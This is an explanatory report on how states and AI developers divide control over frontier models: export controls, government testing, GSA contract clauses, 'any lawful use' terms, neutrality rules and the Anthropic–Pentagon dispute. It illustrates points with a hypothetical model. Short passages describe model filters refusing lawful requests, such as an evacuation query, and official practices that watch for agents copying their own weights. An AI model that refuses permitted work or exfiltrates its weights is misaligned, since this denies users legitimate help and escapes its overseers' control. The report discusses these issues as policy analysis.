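# How governments and private developers share control of frontier AI systems

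## What states and developers can each control

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software through which people use it. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and hold their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Nobody can run a model without its weights. In government, armed forces and civil services want to use the models, and security agencies want to know whether a new one could help an attacker break into computer networks. Legislators want rules for releasing models, and some politicians want the public to own part of the companies.

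In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a chain that runs from the model through computing power and applications to deployment. The chain crosses borders, and no single organisation controls it. Different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and Rosenbacke and colleagues see no structure that currently connects the three.

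### One model from chips to income

When an American company trains a frontier model, the company and its suppliers make most of the decisions by default. A state that wants a say must either use a legal instrument or ask the company to cooperate. It can write a term into a contract, which works only if the company wants the sale. It can require an export licence, which is permission to send particular goods or technology abroad. It can make a supply-chain designation, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which excludes the supplier's products from covered contracts. It can also pass a statute or buy shares in the company.

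| Point of control | Who decides by default | How a state can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies, developer | Export licence; planning and energy statutes |
| Training | Developer | Request; statute |
| Custody of the weights | Developer and its cloud host | Export licence; security terms in a contract |
| Safeguards | Developer | Request to test; contract term |
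| Release | Developer | Request for early access; statute |
| Choice of customers | Developer | Export licence; designation |
| Permitted uses | Developer, through its terms | Contract term; statute |
| Income | Developer's shareholders | Shareholding; tax statute |

The state whose companies make the chips has the most control at the chip stage. The US Commerce Department administers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, so a foreign developer that wants advanced American chips may need the department's permission. Larch's maker is building at home, so it needs land, electricity and local permits but no export licence.

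A developer does not need a licence to train a model in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, offers developers a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

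On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory inside the US Commerce Department, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its partners were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), a military agency that collects signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, one recommendation is that a company start or resume a training run only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, which leaves the decision with the company's executives. The European Union's AI Act goes a little further by requiring developers to notify the European Commission when the computing used in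 training passes a set threshold, but it does not make them ask for permission.

(The "SI" in that title stands for super intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that it covers agencies' official communications and non-statutory documents.)

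Once trained, Larch is a very large file of weights. While the company keeps that file on servers it owns or rents, every user reaches the model through the company, which can watch for misuse and cut a user off. If the company installs a copy on a government's classified network, it may no longer be able to see how the model is used. If it publishes the file, Larch becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and neither the company nor the state controls most later decisions about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a supervisor with the authority to stop work inside every frontier laboratory, concede that once weights are published, there is no company in which to place the supervisor. Theft has much the same effect as publication, so the October practices tell operators to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights.

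Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain tasks. Unlike a written rule, they act directly on a request, even if no one at the company learns of it. Governments are involved mainly as testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. (CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; the older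 name is used here.) The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, does similar work, also by agreement.

The company decides when to release Larch once it is ready. A government's mildest option is to ask to test the model before customers get it. Under the White House order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to help set the level of cyber capability above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Officials finished the framework for this in August 2026 but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to. Six companies have also signed a separate accord with the administration. According to CNA's *US administration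 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed at a meeting on December 3 to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Europe relies on a statute instead. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces an act that lets the Commission restrict a model's availability on the EU market.

Larch's maker may sell to whomever it likes, within sanctions and export law. The Commerce Department can further restrict one company's sales by sending it an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a named export. The department used its export powers on a frontier model in June 2026. The Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) can decline to buy, as can the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that civilian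 agencies can use. A supply-chain designation also keeps the product out of other contractors' covered work. The Department of Defense applied one to Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over use limits.

Use limits are a developer's rules on what a customer may do with its model, either written into the contract or built into the model. An any-lawful-use term lets the government use the system for any purpose the law allows, whatever the developer's own rules. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a risk it terms "supplier boundary control", in which a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service can change what an armed force can do in practice. Public guidance on buying AI already recommends some protection, such as a right to return to an earlier version and an evaluation before a new version goes into service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026)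 points out that security-cleared contractors build many of the operational systems, so permission to use Larch may have to pass through two contracts before it reaches a soldier.

Finally, profits go to the shareholders, and a state ordinarily gets its part through tax. If the state buys shares, it may acquire votes or only a claim on the profits. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) notes that a party can obtain part of another firm's profits by contract and needs ownership only if it wants control of the assets. A public stake without votes would give the treasury income from Larch but no say over its release.

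### One state in five roles

So the same state may deal with Larch's maker as a customer, tester, security authority, regulator and shareholder. These roles can conflict. Suppose that testers discover, two weeks into their 30 days, that Larch can break into hospital networks. The testers would want more time. The military, which had planned to start using the model next month to defend its own networks, would want it on schedule. A security authority may want to keep both the model and the finding secret, while a regulator would normally have to give reasons that the company could contest. If the treasury holds shares, it would also lose money with every week of delay.

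Some of this tension already exists inside the US government. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, and the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, a major customer of AI developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note more generally that a government regulates companies it depends on for its own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes.

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that CAISI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. It could use the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British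 counterpart's. The administration's AI task force also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, so a department that buys AI systems takes part in discussions of their safety. Reporting to the White House could also discourage voluntary testing, because a company that lends out a model without its safeguards does so partly on trust, and it has less reason to be open if the tester's findings go straight to an office that can punish it.

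A government can still be both regulator and customer of the same companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites space launch, where early commercial companies flew under licences from the Federal Aviation Administration while the government was their dominant customer. The paper takes this as a sign that strategic technologies end up under government authority whatever their origin. The precedent also supports the narrower point that a government can assign the two roles to separate agencies, since the agency that licensed the launches did not buy the rockets.

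### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Nobody can foresee every use of a new technology and write it into a contract. This problem, which economists have studied since the 1980s, underlies the quarrels over use limits. In *The costs and benefits of ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguished specific rights, which the parties list in the contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) argues that owning an asset means having residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

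His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract covers the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but a decade later the plant needs coal with little ash, which the contract does not cover. The mine's owner can keep delivering the cheaper, dirtier kind, and can charge a high price to switch because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, he could have ordered the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to look for improvements, since the new owner could take part of the gain.

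Larch can put its buyer in the same position. Suppose the Department of Defense contracts to use it for translation, logistics and network defence. Two years later, officers want it to sort intercepted messages from a new war zone. This use is lawful and worth $40 million to the department, but the contract does not mention it. If the developer has the right to approve new uses, the department must either buy its permission or spend $30 million moving to a rival that allows the work. Moving would still leave the department $10 million better off, so it would pay at most $30 million for permission to stay. If the two sides split that sum evenly, permission costs $15 million. Under an any-lawful-use term, the department would pay nothing extra for the new use. A department that expects this problem may also pay to keep two suppliers from the start, much as Hart's power plant might locate equally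 far from several mines.

Grossman, Hart and Moore assume in their models that the parties bargain to an efficient result. But a developer that objects on principle will not sell its permission at any price. The department then bears the full $30 million cost of moving to a rival, or loses the use if every rival also refuses.

Even when an any-lawful-use term gives a state residual control over a model's uses, the developer still decides how to train the next version and what that version will refuse, unless the contract covers those decisions too. In Hart and Moore's account, an owner can dismiss particular workers whose performance he dislikes, whereas a customer can "fire" only the entire firm. But Hart also observes that buying a mine is not worth much if its manager is indispensable. Similarly, a state that took over Larch's weights but lost the researchers would have an ageing model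 without a successor.

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to public services. A private prison company can save money in ways its contract doesn't forbid, such as hiring unqualified guards. A state that runs the prison itself can prevent this, but its warden has less incentive to innovate. The three concluded that private provision makes sense for garbage collection but not for armies or police. A frontier model used by the military is hard to classify this way, because rapid private innovation made it worth having but its uses may include force.

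Hart came to doubt part of the theory's foundations. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could write procedures into a contract that would achieve the same results as ownership. Hart knows of no case in which anyone has used them, and he concluded that real parties are not fully rational. That weakens the formal argument for ownership but not the observation that contracts have gaps. The parties could still use simpler procedures, such as a joint panel to rule on new uses, instead of letting one side decide every open question.

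### The competing views

Supporters of the any-lawful-use term hold that a government answerable to voters and courts should decide how to use what it buys, without a vendor's veto. Defenders of use limits reply that the developer knows best where its model fails and should be free to refuse to supply it for dangerous work, even when that work is legal. Proponents of national security powers want the executive to be able to stop a model quickly if its spread would endanger the country. Those who prefer voluntary cooperation expect testing agreements to keep pace with the technology better than binding rules would. Advocates of a statutory regulator want any power to block a model to be based on published criteria and open to challenge in court. Advocates of public ownership want the public to have votes in the companies and a share of their profits, because so much depends on the companies.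 Others trust neither a government nor a company with that much power, and would spread control across many holders, partly through open-weight models.

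## The case for letting the government make any lawful use of what it buys

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, stated this view plainly on January 9, 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

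The argument for such a term starts from who has authority over the state in a democracy. Elected officials direct soldiers and civil servants, within statutes that the legislature passes and the courts apply. Voters can remove those officials, and judges can stop them if they break the law. A company's terms of use come from managers who answer to shareholders. If the company blocks a lawful use, it overrules people with a public mandate, and nobody outside the company can hear an appeal. Supporters of the term hold that when officials judge badly, Congress, the courts and the voters should correct them, not the company.

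Supporters also argue that developers' restrictions make a model less reliable. Suppose an officer planning a night evacuation asks a model which bridges an armed group could block, and with what weapons. A filter meant to stop people planning attacks blocks the request. The filter can't take the evacuation into account, and the engineer who wrote it is off duty. An armed force that expects such refusals must keep a second way of doing the same work, which takes away much of the benefit of buying the model.

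Hegseth himself based his argument mostly on the need for speed. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a related complaint in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". These judgements about danger don't follow from the argument about authority. Someone could agree that elected officials should decide how fast to go and still think they have chosen badly.

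Much then depends on what the law forbids. Defense One (2026) interpreted "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Some of the rules that now restrain military AI, such as the directive on autonomy in weapons, are the department's own policy, which officials can change without asking Congress. Hegseth's strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The argument from democratic authority is therefore stronger where Congress has legislated than where the only limits are the executive's own policies.

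### From a defence memorandum to a civilian clause

Officials can put this view into practice through purchasing, without a new statute. They write the term into the standard contract, and a company that wants the sale has to accept it. Hegseth's 180-day deadline passed on July 8, 2026, but public documents do not make clear whether his department met it.

By then the idea had reached civilian purchasing. On March 6, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause with very similar wording. The government had recently broken publicly with Anthropic, which had refused to give up its use limits, and the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) treated that dispute as the background to the draft. GSA meant to add the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from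 which agencies order.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a seller to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the discretionary policies of the seller or the model's developer, though GSA said this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. On a natural reading, a company would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked lawful requests, but could have kept refusals the model had learned in training. That would have given developers good reason to train in any limits they were determined to keep.

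The draft also overrode any conflicting commercial terms. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), that included terms of sale and service the government had previously accepted. However, buyer and seller could jointly revise the licence paragraph for a particular order, so an agency content with a developer's limits could have agreed to them. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* pointed out that GSA did not define "lawful Government purpose", so an agency that wanted the full licence would have had a lot of room to interpret the phrase.

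The draft also required sellers to use only American AI systems and barred any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The government would own all custom work done for it, including a model fine-tuned (trained further) on its data. The seller would keep the underlying model but could not use the custom version for anyone else, and would have to delete that version when the contract ended. The seller would also be responsible for every "service provider" behind its product, which GSA defined as any entity that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract.

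Contractors objected strongly, and on June 17 GSA published a new version for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It replaced the any-lawful-purpose licence with one "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA also dropped the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

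Contractors gained several protections. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists ownership of the material they bring to a contract and a right to withhold source code, weights and trade secrets. Contractors would also get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before becoming liable for the cost of removing a system that failed the political-neutrality rules described below. But GSA removed the freedom to revise the clause order by order, and any adjustment now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

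GSA issued the final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The table compares the three versions.

| | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | The contract is for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and its data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
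| Foreign AI | Banned, components included | Contractor must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Same preference, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for all of them | Separate clauses for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
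| Cost of removing a failed system | Contractor pays, without a cap | Capped at a share set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |
| Conflict with commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* doesn't mention a return of the broad licence, so the any-lawful-use term seems never to have taken effect in GSA's civilian purchasing. The government did gain the power in the last round to suspend use of a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.

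The clause is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from GSA's own regulations. It stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA has promised another round of public comment before making it a regulation. It applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6.

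### The "unbiased AI" conditions

The neutrality rules are older than the any-lawful-use term and come from the same idea, that a supplier's views should not steer a public official's tools. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, large language models that agencies buy must be truthful on factual questions, admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, and be neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's ban on manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in a partisan judgement unless the user asks for it or can readily see it.

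GSA used the order as a selling point almost immediately. When it added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic products to its Schedule in August 2025, the official in charge of the programme said the agency was looking for "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

The detailed rules came from Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget. On December 11, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. A vendor must supply at least the following:

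- the developer's acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, the system or the training data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

For a more sensitive use, an agency can also ask about training, hidden instructions to the model, content filters, the results of bias tests and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought advised against demanding the model's weights. Agencies should make the requirements "material" to the contract, so that they can terminate it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

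Vought's approach to use limits was milder than Hegseth's. He asked vendors to give agencies their acceptable use policies, but he did not tell agencies to reject a model because it had one. Four weeks later Hegseth asked for models free of such limits, and in March GSA proposed to override the limits.

Hickok (2026) criticised Vought's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must add the memorandum's terms to those contracts before extending them, but sooner only where practicable.

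It is harder to settle who decides what counts as neutral. GSA's clause lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" with its own benchmarks. Under the June draft, GSA had to disclose those benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor, so a developer could not know beforehand which answers would count against it. The democratic argument supports a government's authority over its own work, but a developer normally trains one model for all its customers, so a rule about training also affects people who never chose to have the government shape the answers they get. Agencies can reduce this effect by asking for one of the controls Vought lists, adjustable instructions that apply only to their own users.

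GSA softened its neutrality rule in September, but on October 20 the Department of Defense's head of contracting policy sent out model contract language built on both principles and told staff that compliance was mandatory. A contractor gets 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an AI answer appears to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Vought's memorandum still binds civilian agencies, regardless of what GSA left out of its own clause.

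### A small firm and another company's model

Most of these duties fall on whoever signs the contract, who is often not the developer. Suppose a benefits office orders a tool for summarising letters from a twelve-person firm for $400,000. The tool sends each letter to Larch, the imaginary frontier model from the previous section, which runs on its maker's servers. The firm pays Larch's maker $30,000 a year on standard terms, which forbid using the model to accuse anyone of fraud.

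Under the March draft, the office could have decided after six months to have the tool flag letters from suspected fraudsters. The firm would have licensed the system for any lawful purpose. If flagging the letters was lawful, the firm would have been in breach, because Larch's filters would have blocked the request and the firm could not remove them. The firm would also have had to establish that nobody outside the United States had made any AI component of Larch, which only Larch's maker could know.

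The firm is better off under the June draft's narrower licence, because if the order covers only summaries, the office has no right to demand fraud detection.

The clause now in force still covers the firm's product, because a language model is central to it and the letters go straight into that model. The firm must use its best efforts to vet Larch's maker and pass on the duties for handling government data. It can show compliance partly with an attestation, a signed statement from Larch's maker that it meets the requirements. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor in this position remains responsible even though it doesn't control the model.

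The deadlines are short. If Larch's maker announces on a Monday that it will retire the current version, the firm has until the following Monday to tell the benefits office. If a security incident may have exposed the letters, the firm must report it within 72 hours of discovering it, and Larch's maker may learn of it first. So the firm needs Larch's maker to promise prompt warnings, even though the firm is only a $30,000 customer. Jenner & Block, writing about the June draft, observed that an upstream provider might not even know it was supporting a federal contract.

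If Larch's maker won't sign, the firm can switch to a developer that will. It could also run an open-weight model on its own approved servers. The model's developer would then never handle the letters, so the data duties wouldn't apply to that developer. The foreign-control rules would still apply if the developer had published only the weights and kept its code and data private. If the office terminates the contract because the firm didn't comply, the firm could owe up to $100,000 for removing the tool, which may be a year's profit for a business of that size.

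### How well the case holds up

Supporters dispute that the government can take its business elsewhere like any other customer. They argue that only a handful of companies make frontier models, that switching is expensive once officers have built their work around one, and that the government may not learn of a limit until someone runs into it. Hegseth also wants every new model within 30 days, which narrows the choice further.

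But his strategy also requires programme managers to build systems from replaceable parts, with enough documentation for an outside company to swap one out. GSA's clause likewise requires sellers to let agencies export their data in open formats. The better those measures work, the easier it is for the government to leave a supplier, and the less it needs an any-lawful-use term.

A published contract term is also fairly mild, because a developer who dislikes it can decline to bid. The Department of Defense went further with Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on what Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* calls a broad reading of the supply-chain security law. A government's right to control its own conduct justifies a contract term more easily than it justifies keeping a company's products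 out of other firms' work.

Critics also object that terms written for war end up in office software. GSA's March draft covered every kind of agency that buys through GSA, and state and local governments buy from the Schedule too. Part of the official case still applies to civilian agencies. A benefits office answers to legislators and courts just as an army does, and it is no more obvious that a software company should decide how the office investigates fraud. The argument from reliability is much weaker, however, because when a model refuses to summarize a document, a clerk loses some time but no military operation is at risk. GSA's June revision suits this difference fairly well, since it gives an agency the uses described in its order and requires it to negotiate for others.

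Strict terms might also drive bidders away. In an April 2025 announcement by the White House (2025), the federal chief information officer said agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of bureaucracy and outdated procurement. In comments to GSA on August 3, the trade group PSC (2026) welcomed the June draft's narrower licence but warned that some of the remaining burdens could be disproportionate. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections that month. Even after the final text appeared, Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found both relief and worry about how it would work in practice.

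These complaints come from companies with an interest in lighter terms, and none includes a count of bidders who actually left. But GSA gave up its broadest demand within four months, which shows that the government's buying power has limits. The twelve-person firm can't spread the cost of compliance over many contracts as large companies can, so if strict terms do drive sellers away, small ones will probably leave first.

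Supporters can answer that the developers' own limits also burden small sellers. A firm that builds on models from three developers has to follow three use policies. Each policy can change during a contract, and the firm's government customer may not have read any of them. A single any-lawful-use term would have spared the firm that work if all three developers had accepted it.

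## The case for letting developers set limits on government use

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known defence of use limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published it on February 26, 2026, a day before the Department of Defense's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits. He agreed that the military makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to supply Claude, Anthropic's model, for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

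Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that no current frontier system was reliable enough to run them. A developer has watched its model fail in tests, so it may know of weaknesses that a buyer would discover only in use. A source close to Anthropic said that models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could cause "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation" (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*).

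A model needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its output. Suppose the imaginary model Larch scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It recognises 19 of the launchers but also flags about 100 other vehicles, or 1% of the rest. An officer who reviews the flags has to check only about 120 vehicles instead of 10,000, but if a drone fires at every flagged vehicle, about five out of six strikes hit the wrong one.

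Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would hold even if Claude worked perfectly. He argued that the law has not caught up with AI, which can automatically assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for a whole population. A contract that allows every lawful use would then allow uses that legislators never had to consider.

He also relied on the ordinary freedom of a business to turn down work it thinks is wrong. He wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree, and accepted that the department could choose another contractor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that everyone agreed the department could stop using Claude and find a vendor with fewer conditions.

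Better models would weaken the reliability objection, which the department could check with its own tests, but they would strengthen the surveillance objection, because a more capable model can extract more information from the same records.

### From the 2025 award to the break

The department accepted both limits for about a year before objecting to them. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The policy for these models was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*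 (2026). While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). Reporters later obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The companies also promised to brief the Pentagon on the risks of upcoming models and to join it in simulated exercises.

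Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. That conflict could also affect a developer's judgement of where its model is unreliable, although a developer that calls its model unfit for a paying customer's purpose is at least arguing against a sale.

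The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two in dispute.

From December 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued the matter by email. Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*, quotes Michael calling Amodei's conditions "just not workable" and rejecting any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not address his concern. In January he told Michael that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail and was not second-guessing the department's operational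 expertise. He also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

The military was already using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used it in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Anthropic responded that it had not discussed specific operations with the department, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon may sever Anthropic relationship over AI safeguards*. That fits Amodei's position, since he wanted to limit broad categories of use but not individual missions.

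Michael's side saw little difference in practice. A senior official complained that negotiating individual use cases with Anthropic was impractical, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating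 Claude as essential to it.

The department sent a final offer the next night. In CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*, Anthropic's spokesperson said the offer's "legalese" would allow the safeguards "to be disregarded at will". Officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they wanted permission only for lawful work. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, added that the department had no interest in such surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

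One disputed phrase shows how much could depend on a contract's wording. The commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reports that the department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the department decide that no override was appropriate. Thezvi, whose account favours Anthropic and relies partly on unnamed sources, also reports that the department gave way on much of this wording in the last hours. By then it was insisting mainly on the analysis of purchased and public data about Americans. If so, the surveillance dispute was about work the department actually wanted to do as well as who decides.

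Anthropic let the deadline pass. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which led to lawsuits in two courts. Even so, the department kept negotiating for several days and told Anthropic the two sides were "very close". On March 5, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the department changed suppliers.

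### What the other companies signed

OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring. But the published contract language begins by allowing "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. It also bars "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing authorities.

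After three days of criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment. The new text prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and records the department's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further modification, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). As of March 3, the parties had reportedly not yet signed the revision (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

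Google and xAI have disclosed much less. Google's contract denies the company "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its terms. A May release from the department, reposted in garymarklevin's *AI and the DoD*, named eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

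| Terms | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Developer's technical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to February 2026 | Uses allowed by its government policy | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Training; no view of use and no way to intervene |
| Department's last offers to Anthropic | All lawful uses | Limits that Anthropic said the department could set aside | Human oversight, with an override "as appropriate" | Under negotiation |
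| OpenAI, February 27 | All lawful purposes | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information | Barred where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the safeguards, in the cloud only |
| OpenAI, March amendment | Unchanged | No deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Google, 2026 | No control or veto over lawful decisions | Not published | Not published | Not published |
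| xAI, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This claim is plausible for technical control but doubtful for the contract's February wording. Anthropic's policy prohibited two uses outright, while OpenAI's contract mostly prohibited uses that other rules already prohibited. The March amendment to OpenAI's contract narrowed the gap on surveillance.

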